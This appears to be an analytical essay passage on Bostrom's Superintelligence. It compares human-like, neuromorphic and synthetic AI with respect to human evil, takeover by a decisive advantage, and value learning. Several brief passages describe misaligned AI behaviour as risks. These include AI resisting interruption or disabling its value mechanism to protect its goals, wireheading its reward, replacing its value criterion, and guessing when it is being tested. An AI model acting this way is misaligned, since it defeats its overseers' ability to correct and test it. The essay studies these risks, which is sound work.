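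Wanting power may also differ from having it. In *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, researchers aroused a desire for power in some participants, who then did not cooperate significantly less, or punish others significantly more, than a control group. In *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game*, volunteers watched film scenes full of dominance and then divided money between themselves and a girl in need. The scenes' effect on their generosity depended on whether the experimenter was watching. This is a small hint that people who want power behave better when others can see them, so it offers little reassurance about a ruler with nobody to impress.

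The experiments with real power and money give some support to the idea that power makes people behave worse, and the priming studies add very little. No experiment gave people anything close to the power of world domination. There are also exceptions in history, such as Marcus Aurelius, Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who Althaus and Baumann say rose within fairly autocratic systems and still governed comparatively well. But Bostrom claims only that human nature reveals a proclivity to evil "all too often", which is hard to deny.

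### Whether a better person would be safe to copy

A machine with human dispositions would not necessarily do evil. People's experiences also shape what they want, so a good upbringing might reduce the risk.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, is less hopeful about copying an adult. One mistake he says could produce a malevolent AI is uploading the brain of an "unvetted" human as the basis for a more powerful system. He expects this would most likely amplify all the typical human sins, such as greed and envy, and he has the same worry about people who enhance their own minds with computers. His only support is Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. He also doesn't distinguish between amplifying a person's ability to act on greed and amplifying the greed itself. A greedy person who became a million times more capable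 could almost certainly take far more. The experiments on power are meant to test whether he would also become greedier.

If "unvetted" people are the concern, an obvious remedy is to vet them and copy only the best. Bostrom considers this on page 242. He assumes the makers would hope to choose someone of exceptional virtue, but thinks it may be hard to predict how even such a person would act in "radically alien circumstances", with superhuman intelligence and a chance to dominate the world. He grants that an emulation would at least be more likely to have human-like motives than to care only about paperclips, but says that whether this is reassuring depends on one's view of human nature.

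Althaus and Baumann are keener on selection. They think it would be crucial to screen the first people to become emulations, since these people might shape everything that followed. But they also think screening would be difficult, because people can lie in interviews and on questionnaires, and can charm or bribe their friends and colleagues. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but researchers would have to calibrate them on people with a diagnosis, and the most dangerous people, who have good self-control and know how to seem kind, rarely get one.

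An invented example shows how much the risk of choosing a dangerous person would depend on the test and the candidates. Suppose 3 percent of candidates are dangerous, and a test catches 95 percent of these while wrongly rejecting 5 percent of the others. About one in 600 of those who pass will be dangerous. Now suppose the role attracts ambitious people, of whom 13 percent are dangerous, and half of the dangerous ones fool the testers. About one in 14 of those who pass will be dangerous. The makers could use a much stricter test than an employer could, because they would need very few people and could reject a thousand good ones without much loss.

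Screening for traits would not settle Bostrom's question of how a good person would change. The Swiss experiment is discouraging because the more honest leaders began better but had no special protection once they gained more power. Emulation would offer a new kind of evidence, since the makers could run copies of a candidate through staged temptations and see what they did. However, a very intelligent copy might guess that it was being tested, and passing would not show how the candidate would behave at a higher level of intelligence. Althaus and Baumann also warn that even if the first emulations were all decent, competition among them could favor worse ones later.

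So selection would probably make a human-like system a good deal safer than Yampolskiy's unvetted upload, though it is much harder to say whether the system would be safe enough.

### Whether the circumstances are to blame

People often do evil because they are poor, frightened or surrounded by others who cheat. A machine might not face hunger, childhood abuse or competition for its job, so perhaps the same dispositions would be harmless in it.

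Some evidence supports the general idea. The University of Copenhagen's *“Dark” personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025) describes research on whether dark personality depends partly on the society a person grows up in. The researchers compared questionnaires from 1.8 million people in 183 countries with records of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence from about 20 years earlier. People in countries with worse conditions tended to have darker personalities, a relation the university calls "clear – albeit moderate". The comparison can't show that the conditions caused the traits, because countries differ in many other ways, perhaps including how their people fill out questionnaires.

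Althaus and Baumann cite studies that seem to point the other way, in which genes account for roughly 30 to 50 percent of the variation in adult personality and the environment that siblings share accounts for only 5 to 25 percent. But these figures describe differences within a population, so something that everyone in a society experiences, such as a war, could still have a large effect.

Even if circumstances matter a great deal, a machine's may not be better. Many dictators have to reward the generals and secret police they depend on, and they terrorize everyone else to survive. A machine that needed no allies and faced no risk of revolt would have less reason to terrorize people. It would also have less reason to keep them healthy, educated or content, since it would not need workers or soldiers. And an adult copied into a machine would still be shaped by his earlier circumstances.

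### Whether people can condemn human nature

Bostrom judges human nature by standards that came from humans, including the idea that cruelty is wrong. The same nature that tends toward evil also produced compassion, moral argument and the abolition of slavery. Someone might conclude that discarding human dispositions would mean losing the source of everything we value.

Bostrom does not propose ignoring human values, though this would be a good reply if he did. He prefers motives that we would recognize as exceptionally good character in a person, and he thinks they would still presuppose a largely human frame of reference. He wants a system that meets human standards of good character better than the average person does.

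A harder problem is that people disagree about what counts as evil. Yampolskiy observes that an AI built by the Islamic State to enforce Sharia law might seem malevolent in the West, and one built in the West to enforce liberal democracy might seem malevolent to the Islamic State. Each could work exactly as its makers intended. Anyone who tried to remove the evil from human nature would have to rely on human judgment to decide what to remove, and that judgment might be wrong in ways they could not recognize.

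Moral progress has also depended on people correcting one another. Slaveholders generally did not reason their way out of slavery on their own. A copy of one thoughtful person would have that person's capacity for moral reasoning but no opponents it had to answer. The same concern applies to a single mind with invented motives.

### Whether the position is the real danger

Bostrom's sentence is about "any system" poised to gain a decisive advantage, and almost any serious fault would be intolerable in such a system, including slightly wrong goals in an engineered machine. One could therefore argue that the problem is unchecked power, and that the remedy is to make sure nobody has it. Althaus and Baumann note that democracy, the separation of powers and other checks and balances already exist largely for this purpose. Society includes many narcissists and some sadists, and it mostly withstands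 the harm they do. If many human-like systems shared power, institutions designed for humans might even work better on them than on machines with unfamiliar motives.

If people could reliably prevent any system from gaining a decisive advantage, it seems Bostrom's reason for avoiding human motives would lose most of its force, and ordinary human faults would again be problems to manage. But prevention has to work every time, including in a sudden takeoff that nobody expected.

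Some of the checks that restrain human rulers might also fail against machines. Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), points out that computers, unlike kings, can reprogram their servants to want to obey. Death is another check, but Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who, with an obedient superintelligence and a digital copy of himself, might rule forever. It would be sensible to try to divide power and to improve the motives of whatever might end up with it.

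### Cruelty and indifference

A human-like ruler might be cruel. A machine that cared only about paperclips would be indifferent to people, and it might kill everyone because their bodies and cities were in the way. Most of Bostrom's book is about this indifference, but his argument on page 190 draws attention to cruelty. If engineers could build nothing better than these two, someone would have to decide which was worse.

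Tomasik, who cares above all about preventing suffering, tried to estimate how much suffering each kind of system would cause if it spread through space. He made up the numbers, in arbitrary units, and warns that they have "huge error bars". The last row gives the totals.

| Source of suffering | AI with alien goals | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and subprograms that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
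| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Bizarre or extreme projects | −10 | |
| Preserving or simulating wild nature | | −3.2 |
| Simulated worlds that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Possible ways to enlarge the universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The totals are effectively equal, given the uncertainty. Tomasik expects humans to be both more empathetic and more sadistic than most AIs, so his estimate for a human-inspired AI includes less suffering from experiments but more from sadism. Sadism contributes little, and removing it entirely would bring the human total only to −213. The largest contribution is suffering in worlds that people might create for pleasure or interest, such as violent video games whose monsters are conscious. By these estimates, screening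 out sadists would help much less than getting ordinary people to care about the minds in their games.

Tomasik also worries about near misses, AIs whose goals are close to human ones but not close enough. Suppose designers want an AI to fill the universe with happy simulated people, but it saves computing power by simulating them badly, and many go mad. A paperclip maximizer would almost never do this, because its goal involves nothing like a person. The danger is greatest with a near miss, and a distorted emulation might well be one.

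The table leaves out everything good. Someone who thinks only suffering matters could read it and have no preference between the two futures, or even prefer the one in which humanity dies out. Most people also value happiness, love, knowledge and the survival of those now alive, and a human-inspired AI would be much more likely to preserve some of these. For them, the indifferent machine would be worse even if it caused slightly less pain.

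How much risk of cruelty such people should accept depends on how bad they think cruelty is. Suppose a human-like ruler has a 90 percent chance of being decent and a 10 percent chance of being a permanent tyrant, while the alternative is certain extinction. If extinction counts as zero, the human-like ruler has the higher expected value unless permanent tyranny would be more than nine times as bad as a decent future would be good. Someone who thinks it would be that bad should prefer extinction. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for torture should prefer extinction at any odds of tyranny above zero, provided that extinction itself involved no torture.

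## Why Bostrom rates partial copies of the brain as less safe

On pages 244 and 245 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives two reasons to worry about a neuromorphic AI, a system pieced together from copied parts of the brain. Its makers might not understand how it worked, and it would not have human motives by default. Neither reason has much to do with cruelty. He concludes that neuromorphic designs seem less safe than synthetic ones "in expectation", which means on average across the designs people might build, weighted by how likely each one is. He has no doubt that some synthetic designs are less safe than some neuromorphic ones.

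### Copying without understanding

Someone who builds a thing from scratch usually needs a reasonably good idea of how it will work, but someone who copies an existing thing may not. Writing for The Conversation, Bostrom compares this to an exam, in which a student who works out the answers probably has to understand more than one who copies a classmate's. He would like the makers of the first human-level machine to understand it well enough to prove theorems about how it will behave as it becomes more intelligent. Some critics doubt that anyone could verify a general AI this way.

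Research on fruit flies shows how much behavior people can reproduce by copying a brain. Mineault describes a model of the fly's brain that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same threshold and timing, took the relative strength of each connection from the wiring map, and multiplied all the strengths by a single number found by trial and error. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), this was enough to recover much of the link between sensation and movement in feeding and grooming. Nobody had to work out the rules by which a fly decides to eat and write them into the program, though researchers can study the model afterward and learn from it.

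This kind of ignorance is harmless in a fly, but it could let a dangerous trait go unnoticed in a more capable machine. For example, engineers might copy a circuit because it helps machines learn faster, without knowing that it also makes the machines resist interruption. Nobody would notice while the machine was too weak to resist. Engineers who understood the circuit could remove the trait, or at least predict how the machine would behave with more computing power.

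Bostrom's other reason is that a partial copy might reproduce how the cortex learns but leave out whatever makes people care about one another. A high-fidelity emulation would have the values of the person whose brain it copied. In a note, Bostrom adds that a partial copy might also lack the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so its makers could not use their experience of people to guess its abilities at each stage of development.

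Of these two reasons, the lack of human motives makes neuromorphic AI less safe than emulation. Only the lack of understanding makes it less safe than synthetic AI, which would not have human motives by default either.

| Design | Must its makers understand how it thinks? | Would it have human motives by default? |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation | No | Yes |
| Neuromorphic AI | No | No |
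| Synthetic AI, as Bostrom pictured it | Usually | No |

### Too human and not human enough

Bostrom's views on human motives seem to be in tension. He treats these motives as a danger when he writes of a human "proclivity to evil", but treats their absence as a danger when he writes about neuromorphic AI.

The two views are consistent. In his remark about evil, Bostrom compares ordinary human motives with motives that people have deliberately improved, which supports changing human motives on purpose, if anyone can. He objects to neuromorphic AI partly because its motives could depart from human ones by accident. Careful changes to a human character might improve it, but arbitrary ones probably would not. Someone could therefore rank improved motives first, ordinary human motives second, and whatever motives emerge from a partial copy last.

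The argument from evil gives no reason to prefer synthetic AI to neuromorphic AI, since neither would inherit human nature as a whole. Any ranking of the two has to rely on the claim about understanding.

A partial copy of the brain could be too human in some ways and not human enough in others, depending on which parts its makers copied. They might include the circuits behind ambition and anger because these made the machine persistent, and leave out those behind pity because they seemed to slow it down. The machine would then have human vices without the virtues that usually restrain them, and its makers might not understand it either. A distorted emulation could end up the same way by accident if its errors damaged sympathy more than ambition. But errors could also damage ambition more, and a machine that shared only the brain's method of learning might have neither the vices nor the virtues.

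### What a complete copy would offer

If a partial copy is less safe because it is incomplete, its makers could try to complete it. On pages 242 and 243, Bostrom considers three possible advantages of emulation over AI, and he has doubts about all of them.

The first argument that emulations would be safer is that people would understand what they could do, because people have a lot of experience with human minds and none with human-level AI. Bostrom finds this plausible for an unaltered emulation. But its makers would presumably want to make it more intelligent, and knowing a person well does not tell you how he would respond to that. Engineers could in principle design an AI to be understandable both as it is and as it changes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, adds that drugs and small genetic differences already alter people's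 thinking and personality, and that making someone much smarter would be a far larger change.

The second advantage is that an emulation would inherit human motives. Bostrom replies that this might require a very high-fidelity emulation, and that even a virtuous person might behave badly with superhuman powers. In a note, he asks how much value would be lost if one random person's wishes shaped the future instead of everybody's. He thinks the answer might depend on how we judge the outcome, and on whether we consider people's current wishes or those they would have after ideal reflection.

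Learning is a further difficulty because, according to the LessWrong memo, most brain models keep the strengths of the connections fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. To run for longer, it would need the rules by which connections change over hours and days, and scientists know much less about these than about how neurons fire. The rules seem to be sensitive to hormones, sleep and small chemical changes. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start with a person's values and then drift away from them, somewhat like a person who has been on a drug for years. According to the memo, the result could quite possibly be someone "effectively drunk or insane".

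It might also be hard to tell whether an emulation had inherited anyone's motives. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reserves the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and calls a model that only matches the original's outputs a "simulation". In its example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A simulation of a kind person could also mislead people about what it would do in a situation the person never faced.

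The third advantage is a slower takeoff. Emulations use computing power less efficiently than AI can, so they would have less spare hardware to expand into when they first worked. They might also gain only in speed and numbers, while an AI could combine all the available computers into one enormous mind. Bostrom still finds it unclear why the takeoff should be slower. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of these pages for an online reading group, mentions an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation, which is that an almost correct emulation might be useless until somebody fixed the last serious error. A slower takeoff would give people more time to respond, but it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, and Bostrom doubts that such an outcome would be good.

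Recent cost estimates suggest that a sudden explosion in the number of emulations is unlikely on anything like present hardware. The LessWrong memo estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take about 20,000 H100s, a chip widely used for AI, and cost 40,000 dollars an hour. If the world had the equivalent of 100 million of these chips by the end of 2027 and used them for nothing else, it could run 5,000 emulations. Better chips or a simpler model of the neuron could change these numbers a great deal.

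### The second transition

Even successful emulation would not remove the danger from AI. Bostrom expects AI to be the more powerful technology in the end, partly because copies of a program could pass skills to one another directly, while human minds have to explain things in words. People who developed emulation first would therefore face two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and a later one to AI, instead of the single transition they might face if they developed AI first.

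Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if AI comes first. If emulation comes first, the chance is 10 percent when it arrives and, if humanity survives that, 12 percent when AI follows. The total risk is then 10 percent plus 12 percent of the remaining 90, or 20.8 percent. This is slightly worse than if AI came first, even though emulation made AI much safer. Emulation would have to bring the later risk below about 11 percent to make the total lower than 20 percent.

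Bostrom thinks that developing emulations first would probably make the second transition, from emulations to AI, safer than an AI transition today. Fast and numerous emulations would be closer to the AI in ability than people are and might find it easier to control, especially if they were copies of exceptionally able people. The leading project could also use its emulations to study the problem. He imagines a project with a six-month lead whose emulations run 100,000 times faster than people, which would give them the equivalent of fifty thousand years to think before any rival emulations appeared.

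The LessWrong memo suggests a far smaller speedup. The chips running an emulation would have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and the author thinks current connections would limit the emulation to about five times human speed. Six months would then amount to two and a half years of simulated time. Many emulations could work in parallel, and a leader that formed a singleton could take as long as it liked. But the early emulations would have a much smaller advantage than those in Bostrom's example.

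Bostrom ends up unsure whether emulation would reduce the total risk, and he thinks it should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about how well humans would manage the arrival of AI.

### What a push for emulation might produce

The calculations so far rest on the assumption that people who try to build an emulation succeed, but they might get neuromorphic AI instead. Bostrom uses Shulman's term "technology coupling" for this kind of link, where work on one technology tends to produce another. Researchers would need much better models of brain circuits to build an emulation, and somebody could use those models in an AI before the emulation was finished.

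On page 237, Bostrom describes a hypothetical case in which emulation would be the best outcome, synthetic AI the second best and neuromorphic AI the worst. People who pursued emulation might then end up with neuromorphic AI, when they could otherwise have had synthetic AI.

Suppose, in the example, that a push for emulation has a 40 percent chance of producing neuromorphic AI, which carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 60 percent chance of producing emulation, which carries the 20.8 percent risk above. The total risk is 24.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for synthetic AI. Even if emulations cut the risk of the second transition to 5 percent, the total would be 20.7 percent, and the push would still do slightly more harm than good.

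These results depend heavily on the 40 percent. Bostrom calls the degree of coupling debatable. In favor of strong coupling, he lists AI methods that came from biology or psychology, including artificial neurons and genetic algorithms. He also lists questions about the brain whose answers might help AI researchers, such as how it holds structured information in working memory.

An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which the AI model Claude mostly wrote, points the other way. It lists 20 major innovations in deep learning, the method behind current AI, and finds that only two owe a strong debt to neuroscience: the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to recognize images. It also estimates that spending 100 million dollars on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by roughly a day, though this estimate is very rough and concerns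 when AI arrives, not which kind arrives first. But if neuroscience now contributes only a few percent of AI progress, a brain-like design is unlikely to overtake other designs. If the chance of neuromorphic AI in the example is 2 percent instead of 40, the total risk falls to 21 percent, and about four fifths of the remaining disadvantage comes from the second transition.

The coupling could strengthen again if current methods stopped improving and the missing idea turned out to be in the brain. The appendix describes a 20 percent chance per decade of such a discovery as generous.

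Bostrom suggests in a note that supporters of emulation could reduce the spillover by funding better scanning, which would help AI less than better models of how neurons compute. The idea is sensible, but mapping the brain is already further along than recording what neurons do, and a program that funded only scanning might produce excellent maps that nobody could run as emulations.

### How close emulation is

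Scientists have mapped the whole brains of some small animals but only tiny pieces of larger brains. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample mapped in the same detail is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

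Brain mapping is getting cheaper, mainly because AI has taken over much of the checking. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for the images and another $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. According to the 2025 report published with his article, newer methods have cut the cost of correction to about that of the images, which would make a mouse map expensive but no longer unrealistic.

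The most complete recent result is the map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Fly brains may also be unusually easy to copy, because wiring determines much of what they do, according to Mineault, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex.

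In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems attracted millions of views with a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. A program passed signals between Shiu and colleagues' brain model and a simulated body every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The brain model activated a few neurons that the team had connected to controls for speed, turning and grooming, but separate software, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. Eon Systems acknowledges this, and also that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

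The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body this capable can hide failures in the model of the brain. Even a random signal might look like fly behavior once the body had smoothed it into steps. The foundation, which promotes emulation research, wants developers to show that activity inside the model matches activity in a living fly. This is the right test for anyone who hopes that an emulation will inherit motives, since a machine can behave like the original without sharing its motives.

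It isn't clear how much of an animal the makers would have to copy. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of the connections between a fly's nervous system and the rest of its body. The results challenge the idea that the brain controls behavior centrally.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A model that learned to predict brain activity without reproducing what causes it would be a simulation by the 2025 report's definition. It could still give AI researchers ideas, which is the kind of spillover Bostrom worries about.

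The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". The LessWrong memo's author expects human-level AI well before then, probably within five to ten years, and thinks the first emulation would still take about a year or more with that AI's help. Bostrom wrote that promoting emulation makes most sense if the two technologies would otherwise arrive at about the same time. That now seems unlikely, so we may never have to choose between an emulation and an AI as the first human-level machine.

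### Whether designed systems are better understood

Bostrom's preference for synthetic AI over neuromorphic AI depends on the idea that designers will understand their systems. This fits a program whose designers worked out each part, but nobody builds the leading AI systems this way today. Engineers choose a structure, the data and a measure of success, and then an automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well. The engineers understand that process, but nobody wrote the methods the finished system uses, and people mostly can't explain them.

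In The Conversation, Bostrom says that methods relying on brute computing power are undesirable for the same reason as neuromorphic AI, because people could succeed with them without fully understanding what they were building. His example was genetic algorithms, which produce many candidate programs and keep the best, but the point also applies to training a neural network. By his own reasoning, current systems lack much of the advantage he hoped synthetic AI would have.

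Interpretability researchers try to recover the missing understanding by studying systems after training. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before it arrived at Austin. When it added two numbers, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is real progress, but it is very far from proving how a system will behave as it becomes more intelligent.

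*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, is more positive, stating that people can see far more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a human. Engineers can indeed record every number in a model, change one and run it again. But they could do the same with an emulation or a neuromorphic AI, which would also be software. The comparison shows that machines are easier to inspect than living people, but it does not help to rank one kind of machine above another. Seeing everything in a system also does not guarantee understanding it, since biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still do not fully understand how its nervous system works.

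A neuromorphic system might still be harder to understand than a language model. It would probably need training too, so its makers could understand neither what it had learned nor how the copied parts worked. On the other hand, they might copy something scientists understand well. Flies, for example, have a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, with activity moving around the ring as the fly turns. An engineer who copied this design would understand it better than anyone understands most of what a language model has learned.

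Bostrom's ranking is about averages, so it depends on which synthetic designs people build. It is convincing for an AI that careful engineers have designed to be understandable, but much weaker for the trained systems that now lead the field, because their makers have also succeeded without understanding how their systems work.

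## Designing motives that are better than human ones

After his remark about human nature, Bostrom suggests that if engineers cannot or should not copy the way people acquire values, they might invent a different way that leads an AI to better final goals than most people have. He discusses this idea for about a paragraph on page 190 and says it is an open question whether anyone could make it work.

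### Why copying the human mechanism looks unpromising

Because value accretion draws on experience, an adult's goals can contain more information than would fit in the genome. Bostrom's example is Harry, who cares about Sally's well-being for its own sake. If they had never met, he might have fallen in love with somebody else and had different final goals, just as a chick might have become attached to a different object.

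This appeals to an engineer who can't write down everything that matters about human well-being, because she would have to build only the mechanism and the machine would pick up the details from the world. But Bostrom doubts that anyone could reproduce the human mechanism outside a human-like brain. He adds in a note that even an emulated infant would need something close to an ordinary childhood, which would be hard to arrange. Its inborn dispositions would also have to be almost exactly right. A child who finds a friend's crying unpleasant may learn to comfort him, while a machine with nearly the same disposition might learn to avoid friends who cry.

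### The artificial substitute

Bostrom's "more unabashedly artificial" mechanism would still let an AI acquire goals from experience, but engineers would choose the AI's dispositions. They could make it more disposed than people are to become altruistic, compassionate or high-minded.

Bostrom doesn't describe how this would work, so an invented example may help. Children who grow up in a village that despises a neighboring tribe will often come to despise it too, because children tend to adopt the values of the people around them. A machine could instead be built to start caring about any creature's suffering once it learned that the creature could suffer. If it grew up in the same village, it would pick up the language and the jokes but not the contempt, so its goodness would depend less on a lucky upbringing.

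Engineers would have to design any such departure from the human norm very precisely, because even a change in a good direction could go wrong in the details. The machine in the village, for example, needs some way to recognize suffering. If it relied on cries of pain, it would overlook suffering fish, which don't cry out, and respond to actors who were only pretending to be in pain.

The machine would also have to keep a largely human frame of reference. Words such as "kind" and "harmful" depend on many human judgments about which cases are alike. A machine without these judgments might fall into perverse instantiation, satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its designers never intended. In an earlier example in Bostrom's book, a machine given the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. Anyone with an ordinary sense of why smiles matter would reject this.

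The mechanism would also have to stop at the right time. Nearly any agent has a reason to protect its current goals, so the AI might eventually see the mechanism as a corrupting influence and disable it. Bostrom says this is not necessarily bad. But if the AI disabled it too early, it would be stuck with a child's version of its values, and if it waited too long, it might acquire good values and then lose them.

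People sometimes resist acquiring new values, for instance by avoiding bad company, but they mostly let it happen. Bostrom suggests some reasons in a note. We are not coldly calculating, and we have no easy way to stop the process. Sincerely acquiring a new value can be easier than pretending to have it, especially if other people can partly see through us. We may also value being the kind of agent whose values can change. An engineer could try to give a machine this last value so that it kept learning about ethics, but the machine would then also stay open to bad influences.

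Engineers could also start with an emulation and adjust its motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. Bostrom notes that MDMA may temporarily increase empathy and oxytocin may increase trust, though the effects vary a lot. Experiments would be easier on an emulation, since researchers could reach every part of its brain. But the emulation would be something like a person, and Bostrom worries that ethical objections might delay work on motives while emulations kept becoming more intelligent, or give the lead to less scrupulous teams.

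### Writing the goals down

A more direct method is to write the AI's goals in code. Programmers would give it a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. The AI would choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The programmers could not list a value for every situation, because any problem much more complicated than tic-tac-toe has too many situations to list.

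Bostrom thinks we could code our goals into a system directly if they were extraordinarily simple, such as wanting more digits of pi and nothing else. Limiting the system's ambitions might also help. He compares ordinary human values, which are much harder to code, to vision. Finding the pepper jar feels effortless because we don't notice the enormous amount of work the brain does to turn signals from the eyes into a scene with a jar in it. Our values feel simple for the same reason.

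Even hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, leaves a programmer with hard questions. She must decide how to weigh a short, intense pleasure against a long, mild one, whether there can be pleasures that nobody is conscious of, and whether running two exact copies of a happy brain creates twice as much pleasure as running one. Bostrom thinks one wrong answer could be catastrophic. He allows in a note that software libraries might conceivably make the task manageable one day, just as a programmer can now combine existing tools to make a webcam that counts faces.

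### Learning what to value

Bostrom is more hopeful about value learning. A value learner has one final goal that never changes, but the goal refers to values the AI does not yet know. As it learns, it changes its beliefs about those values, so it has a reason to keep learning, whereas an AI that acquires goals by accretion has a reason to stop acquiring them.

Bostrom imagines that we write down some values, seal them in an envelope, and tell an AI to realize them. Before reading the letter, the AI could sensibly guess that it is more likely to be about reducing injustice, or even maximizing returns to shareholders, than about covering all lakes with plastic bags. Finding out what the letter says would help the AI realize almost any values it might contain. In the meantime, the AI would avoid irreversible actions, such as taking the planet apart for materials if it thought the letter probably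 concerned human welfare.

Bostrom builds up to a formula for this by way of two simpler agents. A reinforcement learner chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects in the future. If it became clever enough, it could take control of the reward signal and give itself the maximum, which Bostrom calls wireheading. A second kind of agent has a utility function that covers its whole history of actions and perceptions, so programmers could mark down any history in which it deceived itself. But somebody would have to write that function, which is the original problem again. A value learner is uncertain which utility function is the right one, and it calculates the expected value of an action *y* as follows:

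EV(y) = Σ over w of [ P(w | E, y) × Σ over U of ( U(w) × P(V(U) | w) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *y* is an action open to the agent.
- *E* is all the evidence the agent has when it decides.
- *w* is a possible world, meaning a complete way that things might be. P(w | E, y) is the probability that *w* is the actual world, given the evidence and supposing that the agent does *y*.
- *U* is a candidate utility function, and U(w) is the score it gives to the world *w*.
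- *V* is the value criterion, the condition that the right utility function has to meet. V(U) is the statement that *U* meets it. In the envelope example, this would be "*U* is the function that the letter describes".
- P(V(U) | w) is the probability that this statement is true if *w* is the actual world.
- Each Σ is an instruction to add up the results for every world or every candidate function.

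The agent works this out for each action and takes the one with the highest total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has to build a road. It thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the letter describes values concerned only with people, and a 0.3 probability that they also include the welfare of wild animals. Action A is to drain a wetland and build straight across it, which scores 10 on the first hypothesis and −100 on the second. Action B is to go around, which scores 6 and 4. If the result of each action is certain, only the inner sum matters:

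- A: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23
- B: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4

The AI goes around the wetland (B), even though draining it (A) is better on the hypothesis it considers more likely, that only people matter. It would choose A only if it were more than 96 percent sure of that hypothesis. If it could read the letter first, it would choose A in the 70 percent of cases where only people mattered and B in the rest, for an expected value of 8.2. That is 2.8 points more than it expects without the letter, so it would accept any delay that lost it fewer than 2.8 points.

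Uncertainty does not always make such an agent cautious. The scores have to be on comparable scales, because a hypothesis with scores in the billions could outweigh all the others even if it was very improbable. The right utility function also has to be among the candidates. If the AI had never considered that animals might matter, it would have drained the wetland without hesitation, and no evidence could have changed its mind, because it had given that possibility zero probability.

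Nobody could compute the formula exactly, so a real system would have to use shortcuts. Defining *V* is harder. Even "the values in the envelope" must refer to the letter as it was at a particular time, or the AI might replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy. In reality there would be no letter, and the AI would have to infer the values from something like human brains. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to understand easily what we meant, but he thinks it would be hard to make it care. For safety, its makers should ideally do this before it can understand human concepts at all. He therefore calls value learning a research program, not yet an available technique, though he thinks it might be the best solution if it worked.

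### Whether such a machine would be wholly artificial

All of these designs depend on human values. Someone has to recognize exceptionally good character to aim for it, and a value learner has to get its evidence from people. Bostrom may seem to have only moved the human element from the machine to its instructions.

Bostrom moves the human frame of reference rather than removing it, as he admits when he says that it must survive. The move is useful because a machine can use human values as a standard without having human motives. A doctor who treats alcoholics has to understand what a craving is like for them, but she will do her job better if she doesn't have one herself.

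Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, argues that a human standard is unavoidable. In *Value is Fragile*, he points out that someone who breaks an old design rule to make a better mousetrap still relies on a higher rule about what makes a mousetrap better. In the same way, we can't improve on human morals without a criterion of improvement, and he thinks that criterion physically exists only in human brains. This is a good argument against inventing values from nothing, but it doesn't count against Bostrom's suggestion, which keeps the human criterion and changes how reliably a machine meets it.

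Bostrom describes what he calls a "half-baked" idea by the researcher Paul Christiano for separating the standard from the motives. Researchers would record gigabytes of data about how a particular person responds to things, then define that person's brain mathematically as the simplest model that explains the data. The AI's goal would be to maximize whatever utility function this person would write down after working with an imaginary computer of unlimited power. Nobody would have to find or run the model, because the AI could reason about what the answer would probably be. The AI would not have the person's temper or appetites, but it could inherit his errors if they affected what he wrote.

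### How small an error could ruin the result

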